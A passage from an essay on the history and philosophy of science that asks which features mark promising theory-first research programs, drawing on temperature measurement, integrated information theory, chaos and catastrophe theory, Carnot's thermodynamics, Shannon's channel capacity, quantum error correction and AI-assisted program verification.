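Kuhn's observation that acceptable agreement varies from field to field also affects how strictly to apply the rule that two outsiders must get the same number. In spectroscopy, what he called "reasonable agreement" meant six or eight digits, while in the theory of how bright stars are, being within a factor of ten might do. A gap that narrows as people improve their methods is a better sign than early agreement. Measurements of the speed of light, for example, would have failed a strict test in the 1920s. Bokulich and Bocchi list three determinations that the physicist Raymond Birge compared in 1929.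 One gave 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The others gave 299,700 and 299,710, each give or take 30, so neither overlapped with the first. Birge then reworked the data behind the figure of 299,710 and got 299,790, which is within 3 kilometres per second of the modern value.

The philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describes a case in which theory and measurement depended on each other from the start. The boiling point of water was hard to establish as a fixed point for thermometers, though today it looks like a simple fact. José Luis Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that when the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove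 the air, then heated the water to 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Experimenters eventually got a reliable fixed point from steam at standard pressure.

Fixed points were not enough, because liquids expand unevenly between them. Lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a table of three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly requires a thermometer already known to be right.

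In the nineteenth century Henri Victor Regnault made progress in measuring temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, instead of trying to show that any of them was correct. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed to within about 0.3°C, even when he varied the density of the air. Physicists could therefore use air thermometers as a consistent standard, though not one proven to give the true temperature, while William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a definition from the theory of heat engines. Experimenters then had to connect that definition to actual gas thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from standards they know to be imperfect and use them to build better ones.

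If temperature is typical, a good central quantity can go for decades without a satisfactory definition. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of temperature in 1776, but brewers, doctors and chemists all wanted to know how hot things were, and even a poor thermometer was useful to them. By contrast, it isn't clear who wanted measurements from Wiener or the memeticists.

### Phi

Integrated information theory is a useful test case because it has a formula and its future is uncertain. Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004 as a theory of consciousness. It starts from properties that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a unified whole, and derives a procedure for calculating how much consciousness a physical system has. Roughly, the procedure calculates how much the system's present state determines about its state one step earlier and later, and how much of that would be lost if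 one cut the system into parts. The theory's central quantity, phi, is the sum of such amounts across the system's structure.

A computer can calculate phi for a handful of on–off units, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons. For this reason, *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, replaces phi with a simpler quantity.

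In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue that phi is not well-defined for a real brain, so more computing power would not be enough to measure it, though they are broadly sympathetic to the theory. Calculating phi requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. That is enough in a toy network, but what happens next in a brain usually also depends on what happened earlier, at least under the usual ways of dividing it into units and time steps. In that case, the definition does not determine the probability. Because the theory requires comparing every possible way of dividing the system, one such division is enough to leave phi undefined. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has ever computed phi for a real physical system.

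Researchers have instead used substitutes, which they sometimes call approximations. Barrett and colleagues object to that term. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how far apart the two answers could be, whereas gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects them. Every substitute for phi that neuroscientists have measured in brains is a proxy in this sense. When researchers compared several proxies on simple simulated systems, the same change often pushed different proxies in different directions, a disagreement that Regnault would not have accepted in thermometers.

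One proxy for phi has nevertheless been a success. Experimenters stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response through the scalp, and calculate how varied the response is. This "perturbational complexity index" is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, and doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing the index without some version of the theory. They also say its results fit weaker versions equally well, and arguably fit rival theories too. So the program has produced a measure, though not phi itself, that outsiders use for something close to the program's announced purpose.

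It is also unclear what phi would measure if someone could compute it. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the phi of a simple grid of inactive logic gates grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, so the theory seems to imply that a large enough grid is more conscious than any person. Barrett and colleagues answer that a high phi should not be equated with more consciousness, because an inactive grid would have an empty experience that never changes. They suggest replacing phi with several quantities. This may rescue the theory, but they concede that the aspect of experience phi captures is not well defined.

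Experiments have not settled the matter. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested integrated information theory against its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory. Supporters of both agreed in advance on what would count as failure. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the study recorded brain activity in 256 people, and neither theory's central prediction survived intact. Integrated information theory had predicted sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain, but the recordings did not show it. Some of the same researchers now plan to test the theories in monkeys and mice, as set out in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

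In October 2026 the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale argued in the journal *Neuron* that no grand theory of consciousness has proved its worth. Roger Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports their complaint that the core claims are often too vague or flexible to fail decisively. The complaint can apply even to integrated information theory, which has an exact formula for its central quantity, phi, because experimenters have never tested the formula. They tested a prediction about where in the brain activity should persist, and supporters can revise that prediction without changing phi.

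Owen and Goodale's example of progress is an experiment in which Owen's team asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. Her brain responded as a healthy volunteer's would. The experiment came from a clinical question, whether a scan could detect awareness that bedside tests miss, and did not draw on any of the grand theories.

### A number that someone was waiting for

Whether a program has defined a number is too weak a test for a funder to rely on. Phi has a published formula, and cybernetics had a measure of information close to Shannon's. A stricter test is whether people can compute or measure the number, which would rule out phi for brains and any count of memes. But this test would accept the entropy of birdsong, and it would have ruled out temperature in 1776, when the best thermometers still disagreed about the boiling point of water.

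This feature fits these cases best if the number must settle a question that someone outside the program already had. Telegraph engineers wanted to know how fast a line could go. Doctors wanted to know whether an unresponsive patient was conscious, and the complexity index helped them even though phi did not. A funder can check for this early, because the question usually exists before the answer. The funder can ask what a particular person would do differently if the number were twice as large. If the capacity of the 11 percent channel were one bit per digit instead of half, an engineer running at 0.45 would keep looking for a better code instead of stopping. It is hard to name anyone who would have acted differently if a wedding had contained forty memes instead of twenty.

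Requiring a measurable central quantity is a weaker demand than requiring John Wentworth's "True Name", a definition that keeps its intended meaning even under strong optimization. The criterion overlaps with whether engineers need the theory, so a program that does well on both should not get full credit twice. Lacking such a quantity is also weak evidence against a young program. Twenty-four years passed between Nyquist's paper and Shannon's, and temperature took far longer to work out. Support for the criterion is thin as well, because some of the measurable work in cybernetics continued under other names, and the outcome of integrated information theory is not yet known.

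## Results that others can reproduce and build on

Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists learn their trade mainly from solved problems. A physics student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration may still not know how to apply it to a pendulum. The student learns how by working through a falling weight, then a swinging one, until new problems start to look like old ones. Kuhn called such a model solution an exemplar. Shannon's coding theorem became an exemplar for communication engineers.

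In 1969 Kuhn traced a chain of exemplars through early mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real pendulum, whose weight is spread along its length, as a row of Galileo's idealised ones. Daniel Bernoulli later treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum. Bernoulli could use the solution even though mathematicians were still arguing about how to measure the force of a moving body.

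Kuhn held that ordinary research rests on a consensus that scientists acquire in their education, as Nye recounts in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views*. Teachers need solved problems to pass on that consensus, so a field may need solved problems more than agreed principles.

Chaos theory and catastrophe theory are a good pair for testing the idea because both study systems that change over time, and people promoted both widely in the 1970s. Stephen Smale, whose work underlies chaos theory, was in close contact with the founders of catastrophe theory. Elizabeth, in her dialogue with Altair, wanted to study chaos theory because it seemed to describe weather, eye movements and a dripping tap with the same set of equations. She wasn't yet confident that the shared patterns were "genuinely useful and not Big Chaos PR stunts".

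### Period doubling

One of those patterns has a number attached. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found it in 1975 and explains it for general readers in *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, using a formula now called the logistic map. The formula can serve as a crude model of an animal population. If *x* is this year's population, as a fraction of the most the habitat could hold, then next year's is

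*r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

where *r* is a growth rate between 0 and 4. The factor 1 − *x* stands for crowding.

When *r* is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/*r*, the value that stays the same from one year to the next. The slope of the curve there, 2 − *r*, determines what happens to a population slightly off that value. At *r* = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so a population 0.01 too high is about 0.008 too low the next year and about 0.0064 too high the year after, and the error shrinks toward zero. At *r* = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, and the same small error grows each year until the population alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799, which doubles the period from one year to two.

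Someone who looked only at every second year would see a population standing still at one of those two values. As *r* rises further, each of them becomes unstable in exactly the way the original value did, and the two-year cycle becomes a four-year one. At *r* = 3.5 the population runs through 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 and 0.875 before it repeats. Then the four-year cycle doubles, and so on, at shorter and shorter intervals of *r*:

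| Cycle that begins | Value of *r* | Gap since the previous doubling | That gap divided by the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.00000 | | |
| 4 years | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | 4.75 |
| 8 years | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.66 |
| 16 years | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.67 |
| 32 years | 3.56876 | 0.00435 | |

The ratios in the last column approach 4.6692016…, Feigenbaum's constant. Because the gaps shrink so fast, the period doubles infinitely many times by the time *r* reaches about 3.570, and the population no longer repeats.

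The constant matters because it also applies to other formulas. When the map is applied twice, the middle of the resulting curve is roughly a shrunken, upside-down copy of the original hump, and each further doubling repeats the copying. Feigenbaum argued that this repetition removes the influence of everything in the original formula except the shape of the very top of its hump. Any smooth hump with a top rounded like a parabola's, such as a sine curve, therefore ends up with the same ratio, although its doublings occur at different settings. A physicist can predict the ratio for a fluid or a circuit without knowing its equations, provided that the system does double its period.

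Anyone with a programmable calculator could check Feigenbaum's number in an afternoon, although he had no rigorous proof. He wrote that the mathematics for equations like his central one was "just beyond the boundary of present mathematical knowledge".

### A box of mercury

The physicist Albert Libchaber looked for period doubling in a heated liquid, first helium and then mercury. Libchaber, Laroche and Fauve (1982), in *Period doubling cascade in mercury, a quantitative measurement*, describe a cell of 7 by 7 by 28 millimetres, with copper plates above and below. When they heated it from below, the mercury circulated in four rolls. With more heating the rolls began to oscillate, and a small thermometer in the bottom plate recorded the temperature rising and falling. They increased the heating further and noted each point at which the oscillation took twice as long to repeat.

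From the last three doublings they could time, Libchaber and colleagues calculated a ratio of 4.4, about 6 percent below Feigenbaum's value. That is respectable for a fluid, since a system only approaches the constant after many doublings, and the logistic map's own first ratio is 4.75. But the doublings occur at such similar heating levels that tiny errors matter. The captions under their recordings give three of the levels as 3.52, 3.62 and 3.65 times the level at which convection starts, and rounding alone means the ratio calculated from these could be anything from about 2.3 to 5.5. The figure of 4.4 depends on locating the doublings more precisely, which they did by using the frequency of the oscillation to gauge the heating.

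They also measured how much weaker each new, slower oscillation was than the one before it and got a factor of about 5. This test was less useful because theorists had derived two different values, 4.58 and 6.5.

The team made period doubling more likely by applying a magnetic field, which damps the oscillations. They expected other field strengths to lead to chaos by other routes. So experimenters can't use Feigenbaum's theory to predict which systems will period-double, only what will happen in those that do.

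Others could repeat the procedure on quite different equipment. In *Period Doubling and Chaotic Behavior in a Driven Anharmonic Oscillator*, Linsay (1981) reported that measurements on an oscillator at MIT confirmed both the constant and a second number in the theory, which governs how the values within a cycle bunch together. However, according to a lecture from Complexity Explorer, an online course provider, a dripping tap doubles its period but is too sensitive to vibrations in the room to give a good measurement.

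In the mercury case, chaos theory predicted a number that nobody had measured before. Altair, who had not yet studied the history, overlooked this when telling Elizabeth that chaos theory doesn't exactly let anyone make better predictions and mainly shows which systems are predictable at all. That description is fair for weather forecasting.

### An angry, frightened dog

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory and set it out in a 1972 book. It deals with systems in which a gradual change in conditions produces a sudden jump. Thom showed that if no more than four factors control such a system, and certain mathematical conditions hold, the jumps take one of seven basic forms. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the theory and did the most to publicise it. In "Catastrophe Theory", a 1976 article for *Scientific American*, he wrote that its most important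 applications might be in biology and the social sciences, and that it could provide a mathematical language for the "inexact" sciences.

Zeeman's main example was aggression in dogs. He took the idea from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz that a dog shows rage by how far it opens its mouth and fear by how far it flattens its ears. A dog that is only angry attacks, and one that is only frightened runs away. A dog that is both may do either, but is unlikely to stay calm.

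Zeeman drew this as a surface above a floor whose two directions are rage and fear, with the height of the surface giving the dog's behaviour, from flight at the bottom to attack at the top. Where both emotions are strong, the surface folds over itself, so that two kinds of behaviour are possible for the same mood. The edges of the fold cast a pointed shadow on the floor, which is why mathematicians call this form the cusp. Its standard equation is

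*x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0

Here *x* is the behaviour, *a* is roughly how far rage exceeds fear, and *b* is roughly their combined strength. If *b* is zero or negative, the equation has one solution for each *a*, and the behaviour changes smoothly.

Suppose instead that *b* is 3 and the dog is attacking. As the dog becomes more frightened, *a* falls, but the dog stays on the upper part of the surface after fear has overtaken rage. At *a* = −2 the upper solution, which has come down to *x* = 1, disappears, and the behaviour drops to *x* = −2, so the dog stops attacking and flees. Undoing the last bit of fear won't make it attack again, because the behaviour jumps back up only when *a* reaches +2. These numbers come from the model's algebra rather than from measurements of dogs.

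Besides describing how dogs suddenly change their minds, the model implies that the switch will come late in both directions. Zeeman drew a similar conclusion about fish that defend a nest on a coral reef. A fish fleeing homeward should turn and fight only when it is quite close to the nest, but one chasing an intruder outward should keep going past that point before it gives up. A diver could test this by measuring how far from the nest the fish turns in each case.

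Zeeman also had a device that readers could build, the "catastrophe machine". It is a cardboard disc that turns on a pin, with two rubber bands fixed near its edge. The far end of one band is pinned to a board, and the operator moves the free end of the second. The disc usually turns smoothly, but when the free end reaches certain points, the disc swings suddenly to the other side. Marking all those points on the board produces a diamond-shaped curve with four cusps.

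### The attack of 1977

In 1977, the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published a long attack in *Nature* on applications of catastrophe theory. The economist J. Barkley Rosser, who has used the theory in his own work, reviews the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003).

Zeeman's work on a 1972 disturbance at Gartree Prison in England drew some of the fiercest criticism. He modelled the disturbance with a cusp whose two controls were "alienation" and "tension". He measured alienation by adding up punishments and segregations, and tension by adding up reports of sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. He then fitted a cusp to a scatter of points. Critics objected that the measures were arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser thinks the critics were mostly right.

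Their more general objection concerned the theorem itself, which applies to systems that settle wherever some quantity is smallest, as the cardboard disc settles where the energy in the rubber bands is least. Nobody had identified such a quantity for a dog or a prison. Many models also treated time as one of the controls, which the theorem does not allow. The seven basic forms are only a small fraction of the ways a system can change abruptly. Sussmann and Zahler (1978) concluded in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, a later paper on a model of war, that the catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

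Zeeman, the physicist Michael Berry and several others sent replies to *Nature*. The mathematician Tim Poston, who had co-written a textbook on the theory, noted in the references to *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* that they had pointed out many errors and misquotations, and that Zahler's answer contained some new ones. Thom argued that a modeller can account for time by embedding one of the basic forms in a larger system that includes it. Rosser accepts this in principle but thinks it would be very hard to check in practice.

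Some of the criticism has not held up well. Sussmann and Zahler argued that a good local fit can never confirm the overall shape, because one can fit some surface to any set of points. As Rosser observes, this argument would rule out statistical tests of any curved relationship, and statisticians were already developing proper methods for fitting a cusp. Zahler and Sussmann also called Zeeman's model of stock market crashes unscientific because some of its traders follow price trends instead of forming rational expectations. Ten years later the American market fell 22 percent in a day, and models with trend-followers have since become common.

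Thom, however, largely came to agree with the critics. In 1983 he wrote that the complaint about the models' "pragmatic inadequacy" was "in essence well founded", but he defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying situations. In 1977 he had worried that the theory might share the fate of cybernetics.

### What survived

Catastrophe theory kept most of its standing among mathematicians. The two simplest of Thom's seven forms, the fold and the cusp, go back to a 1955 paper by Hassler Whitney, and work continued in singularity theory, the subject they belong to. The mathematician Joel Robbin wrote in a talk announcement that catastrophe theory's uses in classical physics are not in dispute, because physical systems often do minimise something. Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted that engineers could use the theory where known laws supply the equations, as they do for structures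 under load.

In other fields, researchers kept using the theory's ideas without its name. In 1986 an ecologist used a fold to calculate how heavily Great Lakes trout could be fished without causing a collapse. Rosser also describes a 2003 study of lake pollution that relies on a cusp from Thom's book but never mentions catastrophe theory. Hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned the theory in the previous decade, and he suspects that people avoided the term because of its reputation. Aubin's *From Catastrophe to Chaos* quotes Thom's own judgment that the theory had failed in its ambitions but succeeded in practice, because most of his concepts had become standard tools for modelers.

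Zeeman announced in 1976 that social scientists would adopt catastrophe theory as their mathematical language. They did not, so by that standard the theory failed. Chaos theory does better, but comparing the mercury experiment with the Gartree Prison model exaggerates its advantage. Berry's use of Thom's theorem to study waves in 1976 is a fairer comparison with Feigenbaum's work. Chaos theory was also applied too eagerly. Many economists used it to try to explain the 1987 stock market crash, although Rosser thinks Zeeman's neglected model fit the crash better.

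The pair also shows how easy this feature was to misjudge at the time. In 1976 anyone could reproduce catastrophe theory's solved problem with cardboard and rubber bands, whereas Feigenbaum had not yet published. Someone scoring programs only on whether they had a reproducible result would have chosen the wrong one. A better test would have been whether the solution still worked on a different system. Feigenbaum specified what another system needed to have, and experimenters found systems that had it. The cardboard disc worked because of the energy in its rubber bands, and nothing in the dog was known to have the same function.

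That difference became clear around 1982, when experimenters were already using Feigenbaum's results. A funder who waited for this evidence would have been observing success more than predicting it.

### Instruments with descendants

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that lineages of research technology explain why natural scientists, since about the seventeenth century, have agreed quickly and moved on. In his view, scientists inherit equipment, modify it, and use it to produce phenomena that nobody has seen before. Consensus follows because a scientist gains more prestige from the next discovery than from disputing the last one. Collins argued that empirical research can't be the reason, because people did plenty of it before the seventeenth century and social scientists do plenty of it now without reaching much agreement. He expected the social sciences to remain slow to reach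 agreement unless they invented research hardware of their own.

Libchaber's work is a good example. His helium experiments led to a mercury cell, to which his group added a magnet. He and others later used mercury again at the University of Chicago to test another theory of how fluids become turbulent, and the measurements agreed with it quite well. The Gartree figures led to no such further experiments. A sceptic could reanalyse them but could not raise the tension in the prison to observe the effect.

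Collins's account is harder to apply to theory, because mathematicians agree on results quickly and most mathematicians use no apparatus. Techniques of calculation could count as technology. Feigenbaum adapted his from physicists who study changes of state such as boiling, and he noted that the two theories are formally identical. But catastrophe theory also drew on earlier methods, which go back through Whitney to Henri Poincaré in the 1880s. Hardware therefore distinguishes Feigenbaum's work from catastrophe theory better than technique does, which is a problem for a program whose devices don't exist yet.

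### Theories that began without experiments

Several successful theories went a long time without contact with experiment, so steady contact does not seem to be what distinguishes successful programs. The anonymous commenter who answered Altair took roughly the opposite view. Einstein worked out special relativity partly by imagining what someone chasing a beam of light would see. When he derived the relation between mass and energy, the loss of mass in radioactive decay was too small for anyone to measure. Turing did no experiments. Feigenbaum found his constant by calculation before anyone had looked for it in a fluid, though experimenters measured it within a few years of its publication.

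Einstein inherited a great deal of experimental work, as defenders of experiment can point out. His puzzle about light came from James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of research on electricity and magnetism. But counting inherited experiments makes the requirement much looser, so that a theory only has to start from well-established facts. Zeeman could have claimed to meet that requirement too, since he started from Lorenz's observations of dogs.

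Steady contact with data doesn't guarantee success either. Zeeman had figures from a real prison, Gartree, and if Collins is right, whole disciplines collect data for generations without settling much. The mercury experiment was a test that Feigenbaum's theory could have failed. If the ratio had stayed near 9 through repeated doublings, his claim that the theory covered such fluids would have been in serious trouble. By contrast, it is hard to think of any data from Gartree that would have made Zeeman give up the cusp.

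Mathematical work can run the same risk without a laboratory. When Turing proposed his definition of calculation, a rival definition might have allowed a procedure that a person could plainly follow but his machine could not. A single such procedure would have refuted Turing's definition, and nobody has found one.

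## An engineering practice that needs the theory

Project SAPPHO found that firms whose innovations sold well had understood their users' needs better than firms whose innovations failed. Theory-first programs may likewise tend to succeed when engineers already have a problem that the theory would solve. Thermodynamics is the standard example, because engineers had been running steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency.

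### Carnot's ideal engine

Carnot, a French army officer, listed what steam engines were doing by 1824, including working mines, driving ships, forging iron and spinning cloth (reproduced in Today in Science History). That year, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, he asked whether there is a limit to how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether some other substance would do better than steam.

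According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicolas Leonard Sadi Carnot* (2008), French engineers had investigated both questions for a decade without agreeing on answers. Some wanted to replace steam with air, alcohol or carbonic acid. The engineers usually tested individual engines or did calculations for one type, whereas Carnot wanted an argument that covered every heat engine.

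He imagined a gas in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body and a cold body. The engine repeats four steps:

1. The gas touches the hot body and expands, pushing the piston. It draws in heat, so its temperature stays the same.
2. The gas, now touching neither body, goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The gas touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives up heat, and its temperature again stays the same.
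4. The piston compresses the gas further, away from both bodies, until it is as hot as it was at the start.

Because the gas ends in the state it started in, one can compare the heat taken in with the work produced and ignore the gas's changes in between. Each step can also run in reverse, so supplying work makes the engine carry heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

Suppose an inventor has a better engine, which gets more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures. Part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body. The two machines together would then produce work forever without fuel. Carnot took this to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can do better than his and that the most work a given amount of heat can produce depends only on the two temperatures, not on the substance used.

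In modern form, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

with temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. For a boiler at 373 K (100°C) and a condenser at 293 K (20°C), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent. An engineer who wants more has to widen the gap. The highest steam pressure in Carnot's book is six atmospheres, at which water boils at about 432 K. With a condenser at 313 K, the limit rises to about 28 percent.

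Carnot did not have this formula. Like most physicists of his time, he treated heat as a weightless fluid, called caloric. He thought caloric did work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling over a mill wheel, and that none of it was used up in the process.

### A quarter-century of neglect

The book got a long and favourable review at the Academy of Sciences, but almost nobody used it. Apart from reviews and obituaries, the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography finds only two mentions of it between 1824 and 1834. The first edition had not sold out by 1835.

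An engineer who accepted everything in Carnot's book would still have built much the same engines. That explains engineers' neglect of the book better than its difficulty, which the friend who wrote Carnot's obituary blamed. Carnot advised engineers to let steam expand in the cylinder, use a wide range of temperatures and avoid losing heat through the metal, all of which they already knew. He could not settle which working substance was best in practice, because that depended on how hard each engine was to build.

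It is harder to explain why physicists ignored the book. Carnot's reliance on caloric may have put some of them off, and so may his use of a law about steam that experimenters disproved in 1827.

In 1834 the engineer Émile Clapeyron put Carnot's argument into algebra and drew the cycle on a plot of pressure against volume, a type of diagram familiar from James Watt's engines, where the area inside the loop is the work done. Still, no one else took up the argument for more than ten years. By the time William Thomson did in 1848, James Joule and others were showing that engines turn heat into work, which left a gap in Carnot's proof.

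A numerical example shows the hole in Carnot's argument. Suppose an ideal engine takes 1,000 joules from the boiler, turns 214 into work and passes 786 to the condenser. The inventor's engine gets 300 joules of work from the same heat. Driving the ideal engine backwards uses 214 of these, draws 786 joules out of the condenser and returns 1,000 to the boiler, which leaves 86 joules of work. Carnot would have said that they came from nothing. But if work is made from heat, the inventor's engine passes only 700 joules to the condenser, so the condenser loses 86 joules overall. This heat supplies the 86 joules of work, so conservation of energy doesn't rule the machine out.

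Rudolf Clausius showed in 1850 that the theorem was right anyway, by adding the assumption that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. The inventor's pair would break this rule, because someone could use the spare 86 joules to warm the boiler. With this assumption, Carnot's theorem became the second law of thermodynamics. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts, Clausius also used Carnot's principle to define entropy, the physical quantity whose name Shannon later borrowed.

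Engineers eventually used the theory to design engines. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build one that followed Carnot's cycle as closely as he could. But anyone who judged Carnot's program ten years after its launch would have called it a failure, even though it had correctly answered a well-known open question in a huge field of engineering practice.

### Comparing telephone lines

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, had much more use for the theory. In the 1940s AT&T carried telephone calls, telegrams and radio programmes, and was starting to carry television. Its engineers could choose among several ways of putting a signal on a line. One of these, pulse-code modulation, sends speech as a stream of pulses. It needs a wider band of frequencies than ordinary telephony, but equipment along the route can replace each distorted pulse with a clean one, so noise does not build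 up with distance. Shannon began his 1948 paper by saying that methods like this, which trade bandwidth against noise, had intensified interest in a general theory of communication.

An engineer choosing between a narrow, quiet line and a wide, noisy one had no common unit for comparing them. Shannon supplied it with his formula for channel capacity, which for a line with a common type of random noise is

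*W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second, where *W* is the bandwidth in hertz and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A line 3,000 hertz wide with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. So can a line 10,000 hertz wide with a signal only seven times as strong. Dovetail draws a broader consequence in *How theory can help AI safety*: because every medium has a bit rate, nobody needs to build separate lines for text, sound and video.

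Shannon's opening sentence is weak evidence of demand, since most people who write a paper say it is needed. Nyquist and Hartley's work is stronger evidence because it shows that AT&T had been paying people to study the question since the 1920s. AT&T also owned the lines and could change what it built. Carnot, by contrast, worked alone, rarely discussed his research and had no engines to redesign.

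### Quantum computers before there were any

Nobody had a quantum computer in 1994, so no engineer was having trouble with one, though physicists had been discussing them since the early 1980s. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It gets its answers by making some possibilities cancel out and others reinforce each other.

That year Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way for such a machine to split large numbers into their factors. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for instance, it can use the remainders left when the powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For a number hundreds of digits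 long, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to write out, but a quantum computer can find its length without listing it.

Many physicists doubted that anyone could run the method, because qubits are easily disturbed. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit as a backup, and measuring one disturbs it. In 1995 Shor showed how to spread one qubit's information over nine, so that a machine can check whether the nine still agree without revealing the information. Other theorists then proved that if errors in each operation are rare enough, error correction can keep a computation of any length reliable.

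In 2001 researchers at IBM and Stanford factored 15 using seven atomic nuclei in a molecule as qubits. In 2024 Google reported that the error rate fell by about half each time its engineers enlarged an error-correcting code, from a 3-by-3 grid of qubits to 5 by 5 and then 7 by 7. Hardware teams now use the theory of error correction for its stated purpose, but the theory was developed before there was a practice of building quantum computers, so such a practice can't be necessary at the start.

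There was demand for what a quantum computer could do, because the difficulty of factoring protected a great deal of encrypted traffic. This helps to explain why governments paid for the research. But wanting a machine's output is different from being stuck while building it. More importantly, physicists in neighbouring fields already had most of the necessary skills. A group at the American standards institute NIST had learned to trap single ions to make better clocks, and it demonstrated a quantum logic gate on one ion in 1995, the year after Shor's algorithm.

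### Program verification

Programming was an enormous practice in the 1970s, and programs had plenty of bugs. Program verification offered to remove the bugs by proof. A verifier states exactly what a program should do, then proves that it does so for every possible input. A favorite example was a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. Given 48 and 18, it produces 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and stops at 6 and 6. The main step in verifying it is to prove that subtraction never changes which numbers divide both members of the pair, so the number left at the end must be the greatest common divisor of the original two.

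De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main reason was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, find mistakes and use the result elsewhere, and nobody would do this for a program's verification. They imagined a programmer feeding 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and getting back a 20,000-line proof.

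They also thought that success with small algorithms would not carry over to working software. The purpose of a divisor program can be stated in one sentence, but the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for real systems change daily, and changing one line of code can invalidate the proof. They noted that nobody had verified a working system by 1979. Some verifiers answered that proofs would still be worth the effort for missiles and air traffic control. De Millo and colleagues replied that verifying such systems was impossible, however high the stakes.

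Allan Pomerantz, a computing manager in Philadelphia, was relieved by the article. He wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that it had explained to him why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs, and that it was the first article in the journal he had enjoyed since 1973. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also sent a letter. He later complained that the article had set sensible engineers against only the most naive supporters of verification, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

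Verification turned out to be possible but very expensive. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Chipmakers were more willing to pay for verification than software firms were. They can't patch a circuit after selling it, and a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium cost the company $475 million in 1994.

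Then AI made proofs easier to produce. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers already test these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs and waiting for a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude took 239 such tests and proved that none of them can crash on any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. The work took a few weeks.

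A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is about 33 lines per instruction. The imaginary proof of 1979 had 67 lines for each line of code. The critics were right that the proofs would be long and that nobody would read them, but wrong that somebody had to. The effort also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

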